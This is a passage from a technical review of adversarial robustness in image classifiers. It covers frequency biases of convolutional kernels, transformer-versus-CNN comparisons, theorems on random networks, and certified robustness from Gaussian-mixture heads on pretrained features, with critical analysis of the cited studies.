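There are theoretical reasons for this preference. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that transformers that compute highly sensitive functions must lie in very steep minima of the loss. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers almost never compute a function whose output can change at every input. It predicts that transformers cannot learn FIRST, which returns the first bit of a string, but in experiments they learned it at practical lengths. A bias at initialisation therefore does not reliably predict what a transformer can learn.

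### When the simple function is the better one

A simple function is more robust than a complex one if its feature stays predictive and has a large margin in the norm of the attack, or if the disturbance is random and the function is insensitive to it. It is less robust if it depends on a feature with a small margin or ignores many features that would together give a larger margin. It is even less robust if the correlation between its feature and the label no longer holds at test time.

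Noise in the training data can also make the simple function wrong. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on bits with random errors and tested whether they had learned the rule for clean bits. The transformers succeeded on several parity and majority functions, where LSTMs failed, but typically failed on random functions of a few bits. Suppose the rule outputs 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each observed bit is wrong with probability 0.25. After observing three 1s, the chance that all three true bits are 1 is only $0.75^3\approx42\%$, so the best guess on noisy data is always 0. A bias toward low sensitivity further favors this constant answer, although it is wrong for one clean input in eight.

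More data can move a network from a simple feature to a complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare training to compressing a dataset, where the total length to minimize is that of the rule plus the corrections it needs. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example. If an exact rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is always right on the training data, the exact rule never gives a shorter total, however much similar data is added. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark. They also note that the complex feature may itself be unreliable, in which case limiting the data can keep a network from learning it.

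The noisy linear feature of Shah and colleagues doesn't fit this account well. Its value is uninformative for one example in ten, so correcting its predictions on 40,000 examples takes about 4,000 bits. A seven-band rule consists of a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, which take fewer than 1,800 bits even at 32 bits per number. Gradient descent did not find the seven-band rule, even though it compresses the data better.

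The best degree of simplicity bias also seems to depend on the kind of robustness. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied this bias in CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. Accuracy on images from a different distribution and resistance to adversarial attacks were highest at different degrees of bias, so a change that improves one may not improve the other.

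## Convolutional networks and the frequencies in images

A photograph contains patterns at many scales, from the gradual darkening of a sky to the texture of fur, and several of them can predict the same label. A pattern's *spatial frequency* is how often its brightness rises and falls across the image, so finer patterns have higher frequencies. The *energy* at each frequency is the squared magnitude of the image's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. A faint high-frequency pattern can still predict the label, and a network that relies on it may change its prediction after a perturbation that is hard to see.

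Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, at every position in an image. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) proposed that small kernels make networks learn high-frequency features, which then show up in the perturbations that fool them. The theory for full-width linear convolutional networks predicts a preference for few frequencies but doesn't specify which ones.

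### What a small kernel does to the spectrum

One row of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 pixels, so its Fourier transform has 32 frequencies. The *uncertainty principle* implies that a signal can't be narrow in both space and frequency. One form of it says that the number of non-zero entries times the number of frequencies with non-zero energy is at least the length of the signal. A kernel with 3 non-zero entries therefore has energy at no fewer than $32/3$ frequencies, so at least 11. A full-width kernel can have energy at just one frequency, such as frequency zero when all its entries are equal.

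The bound of 11 holds wherever the three entries are. In an actual kernel they are adjacent, so the Fourier coefficients are the values of a quadratic polynomial at 32 different points. A quadratic has at most two zeros, so the kernel contains at least 30 of the 32 frequencies.

Ortega Caro and colleagues use a version of the principle that measures energy. Let $S$ be an interval of positions and $\Omega$ a band of low frequencies. Every filter $w$ satisfies

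$$\|w\|_{S^c}+\|\hat w\|_{\Omega^c}\ge C(S,\Omega)\,\|w\|_2 ,$$

where the two terms on the left are the lengths of the parts of $w$ outside $S$ and of its spectrum outside $\Omega$. If the kernel fits inside $S$, the first term is zero and the second can't be small. For the length-32 signal, take $\Omega$ to be the nine lowest frequencies, from $-4$ to $4$. Any kernel with three adjacent entries has at least 28% of its energy outside this band, while a kernel with nine adjacent entries can have less than 1% there.

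According to their theorem, this extends to several linear layers, and smaller kernels shift the combined filter's energy towards high frequencies. The proof bounds the combined filter's share of low-frequency energy by the product of the layers' shares. This bound fails for a kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels, which has 71% of its energy in the low band. Two such layers should have a combined share of at most 51%, but the actual share is 88%, because averaging twice smooths more than averaging once. The theorem also leaves out the final fully connected layer, which can cancel frequencies that the kernels let through.

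Kernel size alone can't make a linear convolutional network favour high frequencies over low ones. Multiplying a signal's entries alternately by $1$ and $-1$ swaps its low and high frequencies without changing its width or norm. Doing this to the weights in every layer does the same to the classifier. A slowly varying classifier and its rapidly varying counterpart therefore need weights with the same norm, whatever the kernel size, so any preference between them has to come from the data.

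The two extreme kernel sizes suggest how this happens. A full-width kernel in a two-layer network penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients. A kernel of width one only multiplies the image by a number, so the network has the same $\ell_2$ bias as plain linear weights. Suppose the two classes are $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ is the sum of a slow wave of size 1 and a fast wave of size 0.5. The full-width network uses only the slow wave. The width-one network weights the slow and fast waves in the ratio 2 to 1, which puts 20% of the energy of its weights at the high frequency. In images, where low frequencies are strongest, the less sparse solution also has more high-frequency content. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fully connected network has the same $\ell_2$ bias but behaves differently from small-kernel networks in experiments.

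### Changing the kernels

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3 × 3 to the full 32 × 32 pixels. They measured what share of the energy in the input-to-output weights lay outside a fixed low-frequency band. This share fell as kernels grew, and the differences between kernel sizes were larger with three hidden layers than with one.

To test what networks learn, they hid a weak pattern in the Fourier coefficients of the training and test images. Each class had its own pattern that identified it, and they placed these patterns at low, medium or high frequencies. They also tested *locally connected* networks, which use small windows like a convolution but have separate weights at every position. All the networks in the following comparison are linear and have three hidden layers, and the figures are test accuracies.

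| Network | Original images | Medium-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels | 42.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width kernels | 40.1% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All four reached 100% when the pattern was at low frequencies. Depth mattered a great deal for the small kernels, since with one hidden layer they reached only 50.0% and 53.6% on the other two patterns.

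The uncertainty principle alone does not easily explain the result for the locally connected network. The principle applies to this network too, because its filters are just as narrow, but the network made much less use of the hidden patterns. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that narrow filters produce the bias only when combined with weight sharing.

The experiment is also better evidence about the speed of learning than about the final solution. The 98.5% shows that a very accurate linear classifier exists. The fully connected network can represent any linear classifier, but it evidently had not found that one when training stopped. The high-frequency pattern had a thousandth of the amplitude of the low-frequency one, so it had little effect on the gradient. Training lasted at least 40 epochs, and longer training might have narrowed the differences.

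A later version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* by Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), covers five datasets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the frequency below which half the energy lies was higher for small kernels than for full-width ones, both in the networks' weights and in the perturbations that fooled them. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information. The abstract describes the effect as independent of the training dataset, which is too strong given these exceptions.

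### Different frequencies, the same vulnerability

Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including fully connected, locally connected, convolutional and transformer models, with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255. The attacks succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for every network. The architecture affected which perturbations worked, but the networks were about equally easy to fool at this size, so these results give no evidence that larger kernels make a network more robust.

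For a linear classifier, moving weight from one frequency to another doesn't change $\|w\|_2$, so it improves the $\ell_2$ radius only if the data separate the classes better at the new frequency. Blurring the input may stop high-frequency perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the blurring can use low-frequency ones instead.

The norm of the attack also affects the perturbation's spectrum. The strongest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the signs of the weights. If the weights form a slow wave, the perturbation is a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies than the original. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can therefore contain high frequencies that the classifier doesn't use. This may partly explain why Ortega Caro and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35 between the spectra of linear networks' weights and those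 of the perturbations. They report that their findings also held for other attacks, including $\ell_2$ attacks.

### Changing the images

Other studies kept the architecture fixed and varied the data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) searched one frequency band at a time for the shortest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet were far easier to fool at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the lengths of these perturbations were more even across the spectrum.

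They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. For MNIST and ImageNet, the directions with small margins moved to high frequencies along with the image content, although the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one. The architectures still used small kernels, so kernel size does not determine which frequencies are vulnerable.

A second test used CIFAR-10 training images with the high frequencies removed, leaving a 16 × 16 block of low frequencies out of 32 × 32. A DenseNet trained on these images still classified 89.7% of test images correctly, but its margin at high frequencies became very large. Continuing to train a network already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images on the filtered ones had a similar effect.

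This is compatible with the earlier result on low-dimensional data, because that result relies on fully connected first-layer weights. In that setting, weights in unused directions keep their random initial values and leave the network vulnerable in those directions. A 3 × 3 convolutional kernel has only nine weights for each pair of input and output channels, and they determine its response at every frequency. Training on low frequencies therefore also changes the response at high frequencies. Weight decay could also have contributed.

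In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured how much each frequency in an attack affects a network's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the most influential frequencies were high, and adversarial training moved them lower. For ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, the most influential frequencies were low to medium even before adversarial training. Shrinking the images did not remove this difference between datasets.

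They also trained networks on images with some frequencies set to zero. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is therefore an atypical dataset on which to base general claims about which frequencies networks need, although much of the research on this question uses it.

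The choice of frequencies also affects adversarial training. When Maiya and colleagues gave low-frequency perturbations more weight during training on ImageNet, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell. At a weight of 0.9, however, robustness dropped steeply. They suggest that training then neglects medium frequencies, which ImageNet networks also use. On CIFAR-10, robustness also rose at first and then fell steeply, because high frequencies matter more for that dataset.

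Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset. They found the same trends with two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. But both mainly use 3 × 3 kernels, so this result can't rule out an effect of kernel size. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also varied the network's preference for certain frequencies, and found that both the dataset and this preference matter. Perturbations against a model that relied more on low frequencies were more concentrated at low frequencies.

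### Transformers with the same training

Vision transformers combine image patches through attention and use very little convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet18 that they stopped training near the same accuracy. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet18. In a separate experiment, a ResNet18's perturbations moved to higher frequencies as training went on, so stopping early probably reduced the difference.

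The first layer of a vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a convolution with a patch-sized kernel. Smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations, as the kernel hypothesis predicts. Giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. Caro and colleagues later found the same order among models pretrained on ImageNet, with the highest frequencies in convolutional networks, the lowest in vision transformers and hybrids in between. But they took these models from a public library, and such models often differ in training as well as architecture.

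Differences in training can easily make one architecture look more robust than another when the architecture isn't the cause. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early comparisons often set large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues corrected for this in 2021 by comparing a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, using the same optimiser, data augmentation and training schedule. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the two models' robustness was then indistinguishable under several kinds of adversarial attack.

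The transformer kept an advantage over the convolutional network on images from a different distribution, such as corrupted or stylised photographs. Bai and colleagues attributed this to self-attention rather than to pretraining or the training recipe. The result is consistent with transformers' low sensitivity to random noise, but that low sensitivity gives little protection against deliberate attacks.

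More recent work hasn't overturned this result. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites it alongside a 2022 comparison by Mo and colleagues, which found that transformers did not necessarily resist attacks better than convolutional networks after standard training. Dingeto and Kim (2024) made vision transformers more robust, but they did so by adding a regularisation method designed for that purpose. So there is no good evidence that either architecture resists attacks better when both are trained the same way, though the difference on shifted data appears to be real.

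Transformers and convolutional networks are harder to compare fairly under adversarial training, because the same recipe can suit one better than the other. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers often need a careful warm-up and suitable data augmentation to keep such training from collapsing, which is less of a problem for convolutional networks.

The review also reports a much larger gap on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, where vision transformers reached 28.1% accuracy and comparable convolutional networks 6.5%. However, ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. In another comparison, transformers were more vulnerable than ResNets to *phase* changes, which shift an image's waves without changing their energy. Architectures may therefore differ in ways that an energy spectrum doesn't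 measure.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network provides a baseline for what architecture alone contributes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies networks with a fixed number of convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer with one output. All weights are independent Gaussian draws at the usual initial scale. The image wraps around at its edges, and its coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value.

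The activation must be zero at zero and have bounded, continuous first and second derivatives. Its slopes at $r$ and $-r$ must not both be close to zero. These conditions exclude ReLU but allow smooth versions of it.

Let $N$ be the number of input coordinates, counting all pixels and channels. For any fixed input $x$ and a large enough image, Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output, with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. If most coordinates are not close to zero, $\|x\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt N$, so the perturbation is of order

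$$\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt N}.$$

For a 32 × 32 colour image, $1/\sqrt N$ is about 1.8%. The order can't be much smaller in general, because a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of this size.

The proof compares the output with its slope. With high probability, the output has size at most some constant $a$, and its gradient has length at least some constant $C$. Within distance $2a/C$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays at least $2C/3$. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers a positive output by at least

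$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}>a ,$$

which makes it negative. A slightly more careful argument shows that a single straight step is enough.

The constants in the proof are far from practical. Even in the best case, with one convolutional layer and a linear activation, the guaranteed step length is about 15,000, while a CIFAR-10 image with coordinates of at most 1 has length at most about 55. A step of length near 1 would typically suffice in that case, so the theorem is more accurate about how the step length scales than about its size. The theorem also requires the number of channels to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of pixels and to grow little from layer to layer. Ordinary image networks violate the limit on growth when they expand three colour channels to 64 in the first layer.

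An earlier theorem, from Daniely (2025), *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, does cover ReLU. The proof uses the fact that applying the same rotation to the channels at every position doesn't change the distribution of random networks. A substantial share of an input's rotated versions gives each sign, and in high dimension this means that almost every version is close to one with the opposite sign. The proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation that changes the sign, and its bound on the perturbation's length depends mainly on the number of channels. For three colour channels, the bound exceeds the length of the image.

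In both theorems, vulnerability comes from high dimension and random weights, without any learned feature. Neither theorem explains the high-frequency bias. In a linear network with independent random weights, the gradient has the same expected energy at every frequency, whatever the kernel size. This flat spectrum has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a natural image does. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial perturbations of an ordinarily trained network were also spread evenly over frequencies. Because random weights can produce a flat spectrum, it is not in itself evidence that a network has learned high-frequency features.

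The theorems do not describe trained networks, because training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Training can increase the distance from a typical image to the decision boundary by making the output grow faster than the slope, or reduce that distance by making the slope grow in a few directions. In the experiment with filtered CIFAR-10 images, for example, changing only the training data greatly enlarged the margins at high frequencies.

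## Classifiers trained on the features of pretrained networks

The pixels of photographs don't form tight, perpendicular clusters, so the cluster theorems don't apply to them directly. But a deep network may produce such clusters in its later layers. Practitioners often freeze the weights of a pretrained network, called the *encoder*, and train only a small classifier, the *head*, on its outputs. These outputs are the image's *features*. A two-layer head has the architecture that the theory covers, but one must still check whether the features look like the cluster model.

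### How close features come to the cluster model

Li and colleagues computed features of CIFAR-10 images with CLIP's ViT-B/32 vision transformer. They took 100 images per class and plotted the cosine between every pair of feature vectors as a colour map. Images of the same class had clearly more similar features than images of different classes. Li and colleagues give no average cosines, and they describe the match with the cluster model as approximate.

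Higher similarity within classes shows that clusters exist, but not that their centres are perpendicular. All features could share a large common component, for example. Suppose ten unit-length centres, five per class, all have the same cosine $c$ with each other. The distance between two centres is then $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, so no classifier can have a radius above $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. A network that has learned the two class averages has a radius of

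$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{10}} .$$

With $c=0.5$ these radii are 0.5 and 0.22, compared with 0.71 and 0.32 for perpendicular centres. A shared component therefore makes every classifier more fragile relative to the length of the features, but using the class averages still reduces the radius by a factor of $\sqrt5$.

Subtracting the mean feature vector removes the shared component. The ten centres then have cosines of $-1/9$ with each other, which is close to perpendicular. In a 2024 experiment, Min and Vidal subtracted the mean and scaled each feature vector to the same length. They used a ResNet-152 encoder trained on ImageNet and images from Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object classes. They expected the features of each class to form a cluster, and their plot of the similarities confirmed it.

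Unequal similarities between cluster centres matter more than a component shared by all of them. Li and colleagues merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) into one class and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) into a second. Cats and dogs therefore have opposite labels, as do automobiles and trucks. If the centres for cats and dogs had a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs of centres were perpendicular, the best possible radius for the cat and dog clusters would fall to 0.5.

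### What the head learns from two labels or ten

Li and colleagues trained two heads on the CLIP features, each a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons and fixed output weights. One was trained with the two merged labels and the other with all ten. They compared the neurons' directions with the mean feature vector of each original class. With ten labels, the neurons of each output pointed mainly towards the mean of their own class. With two labels, they pointed towards a mixture of the five classes merged into their label, as the class-average theorem predicts for perpendicular clusters.

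The result for two labels is hard to interpret because they averaged the weights within groups of neurons before computing the cosines. The two-label head has 500 neurons for each side, which they divided into five groups of 100. If every neuron had specialised in a single class, chosen at random, each group would contain about 20 neurons for each of the five classes, give or take four, and its average would still point roughly along the class average. The plot therefore can't distinguish neurons that each learned an average from neurons that each learned one class.

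A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence on this point. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer head of 30 neurons, so each group contained only three. If each neuron specialised in one class, three neurons could cover at most three of the five classes, leaving at least two cosines near zero. With two labels, they instead found nearly equal cosines with all five classes, so individual neurons must have mixed the classes. With ten labels, each group again matched its own class.

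But the ResNet18 had already been trained on the same dataset, presumably with all ten labels, so its training directly encouraged it to separate the ten classes. CLIP was not trained to sort images into these ten categories. The CLIP experiment is therefore better evidence that clusters arise without training for them, while the ResNet18 experiment more strongly supports the claim that a head averages them.

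Neither experiment measured robustness. For the heads trained on frozen features, Li and colleagues report no clean accuracies and no attacks through either the features or the pixels. They say only that they chose the widths to avoid reducing the pretrained model's accuracy. Their curves of accuracy under attack come from ResNet18 networks that they trained from scratch and attacked through the pixels.

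### Polynomial activations on 256 hidden classes

Min and Vidal measured the outcome that Li and colleagues left out. They grouped the 256 classes of Caltech-256 into ten superclasses and trained heads of 2,000 neurons to predict the superclass, using pReLU with different powers $p$ and the same training as in their MNIST experiments. Both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose with $p$. They tabulated the MNIST accuracies but only plotted these.

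If the 256 centres were perpendicular, the theory would predict a radius about five times as large for a pReLU head with $p>2$ that learned every centre as for a ReLU head that learned the superclass averages. Each superclass contains about 26 classes, so an attack on the ReLU head could use all 51 or so centres of two superclasses, and the radius would be about $1/\sqrt{51}\approx0.14$. The pReLU head would have a radius of 0.71.

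The test favours the theory because the superclasses had no semantic meaning. Real categories usually contain similar things, such as breeds of dog, and averaging similar clusters reduces robustness less. If two classes have five clusters each, and the centres have a cosine of 0.5 within a class and 0 across classes, the class-average network has a radius of 0.55. That radius is only 0.32 when the centres within a class are also orthogonal, while the best possible radius is 0.71 in both cases. A head trained on natural categories would therefore gain less from learning each cluster separately.

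Min and Vidal did not report which directions the neurons learned on Caltech-256. On MNIST, pReLU helped even though the neurons did not learn individual digits, and it also helped when there were no hidden classes. So the gain on Caltech-256 doesn't show that the heads learned the 256 hidden classes. Training the same heads with all 256 labels could test whether hidden classes explain the gain. If $p$ mattered just as much there, hidden classes could not be the main reason.

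Min and Vidal also don't say whether the attack in their Caltech-256 experiment changes the image or the extracted features, and the two attacks would measure different things. For MNIST, they specify that the attack changes pixels.

### From a feature radius to a pixel radius

An attack on the features tests only the head. Someone who tampers with a photograph has to reach the features through the encoder, and the encoder may turn a small change in pixels into a large change in features. Let $f$ be the encoder, and suppose that near an image $x$ it satisfies

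$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\le L_x\,\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

If the head withstands every feature change of length up to $r$, the whole classifier withstands every pixel change of length up to $r/L_x$, provided the bound holds throughout that region around $x$. With $r=0.71$ and $L_x=20$, the guaranteed pixel radius is 0.035. Without a bound on $L_x$, a feature radius does not guarantee any pixel radius.

Perfectly clustered features don't by themselves make a classifier robust to pixel changes. For example, any fragile image classifier can be turned into an encoder that outputs the vector $\mu_k$ whenever the classifier predicts class $k$, where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The features form $K$ clusters with no spread, and a nearest-centre head has the best possible feature radius of 0.71. But the pixel radius is the same as the fragile classifier's, because a pixel change that alters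 its prediction moves the features from one centre to another. Ordinary image classifiers can come close to this case late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around their mean.

The encoder also limits how far a better head can raise the pixel radius. If two images of different classes can each be changed slightly so that both produce the same features, no head can label both changed images correctly. But a large $L_x$ doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile, because the features may be very sensitive only in directions that the head ignores.

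### Certificates from a Gaussian mixture

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, combined a head of known radius with an estimate of $L_x$ to *certify* robustness. This means computing for each image a radius within which no attack can change the prediction. A failed PGD attack cannot establish such a radius.

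Their head fits one Gaussian to the features of each class $i$, with mean $\mu_i$, covariance $\Sigma_i$ and share of the data $\pi_i$. It assigns features $z$ to the class with the highest score

$$s_i(z)=-(z-\mu_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)-\ln\det\Sigma_i+2\ln\pi_i .$$

This rule is called quadratic discriminant analysis. The first term is a squared distance from the class mean, measured relative to how much the class varies in each direction.

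The scores are quadratic functions of $z$, so it is possible to bound how fast the winning class $i_*$ can lose its lead. Let $m$ be its lead over the runner-up. If the features move by a vector of length $r$, the linear part of the change reduces the lead over any rival by at most $2cr$, where

$$c=\max_{i\ne i_*}\bigl\|\Sigma_{i_*}^{-1}(z-\mu_{i_*})-\Sigma_i^{-1}(z-\mu_i)\bigr\|_2 .$$

The quadratic part comes from differences in shape between the clusters. It changes the lead by at least $\lambda r^2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrices $\Sigma_i^{-1}-\Sigma_{i_*}^{-1}$. When $\lambda$ is negative, this part can reduce the lead further. Setting the remaining lead to zero and solving for $r$ gives the certified feature radius

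$$r=\frac{m}{c+\sqrt{c^2+\max(-\lambda,0)\,m}} .$$

For clusters with the same spherical noise, perpendicular unit-length centres and equal shares, $\lambda=0$ and the formula simplifies to $m/(2c)$. At a centre this equals $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, the limit for any classifier. The certificate can be much too cautious in less regular arrangements, because $m$ comes from the nearest rival and $c$ from whichever rival gives the steepest change. For example, with equal spherical noise and equal shares, the true radius at a centre with rivals at distances 1 and 3 is $1/2$, but the formula gives $1/6$.

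Emmanouilidis and colleagues divide by $L_x$ to obtain a pixel radius, so their certificates cover $\ell_2$ changes to the image itself. They estimate $L_x$ with CLEVER, which samples slopes near the image and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the largest one. The estimate can be too low, which makes the certified radius too large, so the certificates are not strict guarantees. The formula in their theorem also multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator by $L_x$, although the argument requires it on both. If $L_x$ exceeds 1, this formula gives too large a radius, which would matter if they used it in the experiments.

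### When the features are not quite Gaussian

Real features don't follow a Gaussian mixture exactly. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the true features have a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ from the fitted mixture, then

$$\text{certified accuracy on the true features}\ \ge\ \text{certified accuracy on the mixture}-\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

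The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the probability of any event differs by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ between the two distributions. This includes the event that an input receives a certificate.

This bound weakens quickly as the dimension grows. The features Emmanouilidis and colleagues use have 128 coordinates. If these were independent Gaussians whose true variance was 10% larger than in the fitted mixture, $\epsilon$ would be about 0.30 and the bound would allow a loss of 39 percentage points. They support their assumption with Mardia's test, which checks skewness and tail behaviour, and report that every class passed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But passing a normality test does not put an upper limit on the KL divergence.

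The certificate for an individual image doesn't depend on the mixture assumption. The formula for $r$ describes how the head's quadratic scores change when $z$ moves, and it holds whatever distribution $z$ came from. Poorly fitted Gaussians may make the head less accurate or its radii smaller, but they don't invalidate its certificates. Measuring certified accuracy on test images therefore requires only a valid $L_x$, although predicting it from the fitted distribution requires the mixture assumption.

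The experiments also don't show that pretrained networks produce Gaussian clusters by themselves, because the clusters come partly from further training. The frozen encoder was FARE-4, a version of CLIP that Schlarmann and colleagues had already fine-tuned in 2024 to resist adversarial attacks. Emmanouilidis and colleagues added trainable layers on top, with a loss that uses the class labels to spread the features out overall while keeping each class compact. Another term pushed each class towards equal variance in all directions, since directions of very small variance could otherwise make $\Sigma_i^{-1}$ huge and the certified radii tiny. For ImageNet they added a third term that penalised departures from a Gaussian shape.

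### Certified accuracy against other methods

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Most competing methods use *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The margin of the vote gives a radius that holds with a chosen high probability, without requiring an estimate of the network's sensitivity. SmoothAdv adds adversarial training to randomised smoothing, and the ensemble in the table combines several smoothed networks. The results are for CIFAR-10.

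| Method | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Weighted ensemble | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| Gaussian mixture on features | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |

The mixture classifier's lead is largest at radius 0.5, where it is 18 percentage points. At radius 1.0, the lead is only one point.

On ImageNet, the mixture classifier certified 45.7% of images at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. DensePure, which denoises images with a diffusion model before classifying them, reached 67.0% and 42.2%. Another diffusion-based method reached 54.3% and 29.5%, so the mixture classifier was slightly ahead of it at radius 2. The mixture classifier took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 26 and 36 minutes for the diffusion methods and 3.0 minutes for ordinary randomised smoothing.

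It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the clusters. The pixel radius is a ratio with $L_x$ in the denominator, and fine-tuning an encoder against attacks tends to lower $L_x$ whatever shape the features have. The encoder had also learned from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Training the same head on an ordinary CLIP encoder would separate the effect of the clusters from that of the fine-tuning, and replacing the mixture with a linear head on FARE-4 would be just as informative. The competing certificates also don't rely on an estimated $L_x$, so the methods in the table are held to different standards of proof, even where one has a clear lead.

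### How far attacks move the features

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, directly measured how pixel attacks affect features. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, three normally and 45 with one of three kinds of adversarial training at one of five attack sizes. They compared the features of clean and attacked images in the 64-unit last hidden layer. Their measures included how far the features moved relative to the typical distance between two clean images, and whether an image's clean version was still among the ten clean images whose features were closest to those of its attacked version.

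Ismalej and colleagues conclude that ranking networks by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order from ranking them by feature stability. The networks trained on what they call the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy when each network faced the attack it had trained on, but their features moved the most on average. This contrast arises mainly because the attacks differ in strength. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack scales the gradient until its largest coordinate reaches the limit, so most pixels change by much less. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) has the same limit but changes nearly every pixel by the full amount. At a limit of 8/255, FGSM perturbations were about four times as long as those of the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which reduced the accuracy of even normally trained networks by only 5.5 percentage points.

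When all networks are attacked with FGSM at this size, the disagreement disappears. Those trained on FGSM kept 80.4% accuracy, those trained on $\ell_2$ attacks 78.5%, those trained on the $\ell_\infty$ attack 74.6% and the normally trained ones 66.1%. The three kinds of adversarial training rank in the same order by how little their features moved, averaged over the three attacks. The agreement isn't complete, because at the two largest sizes the networks trained on $\ell_2$ attacks did best under $\ell_2$ attacks. Still, these results are little reason to think that stable features and robust predictions are unrelated.

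The study measures how far features move, not how the classes are arranged, so it doesn't test whether well-separated clusters make a network robust. But one result is relevant to where the decision boundary lies. FGSM with a limit of 16/255 reduced the accuracy of the normally trained networks from 89% to 30%, yet about 87% of the attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours in the 64-dimensional feature space. Many images were therefore classified differently without moving far. One would expect this if the boundary passes close to otherwise distinct clusters, as it does for a head that has learned class averages, but overlapping classes would produce the same result.
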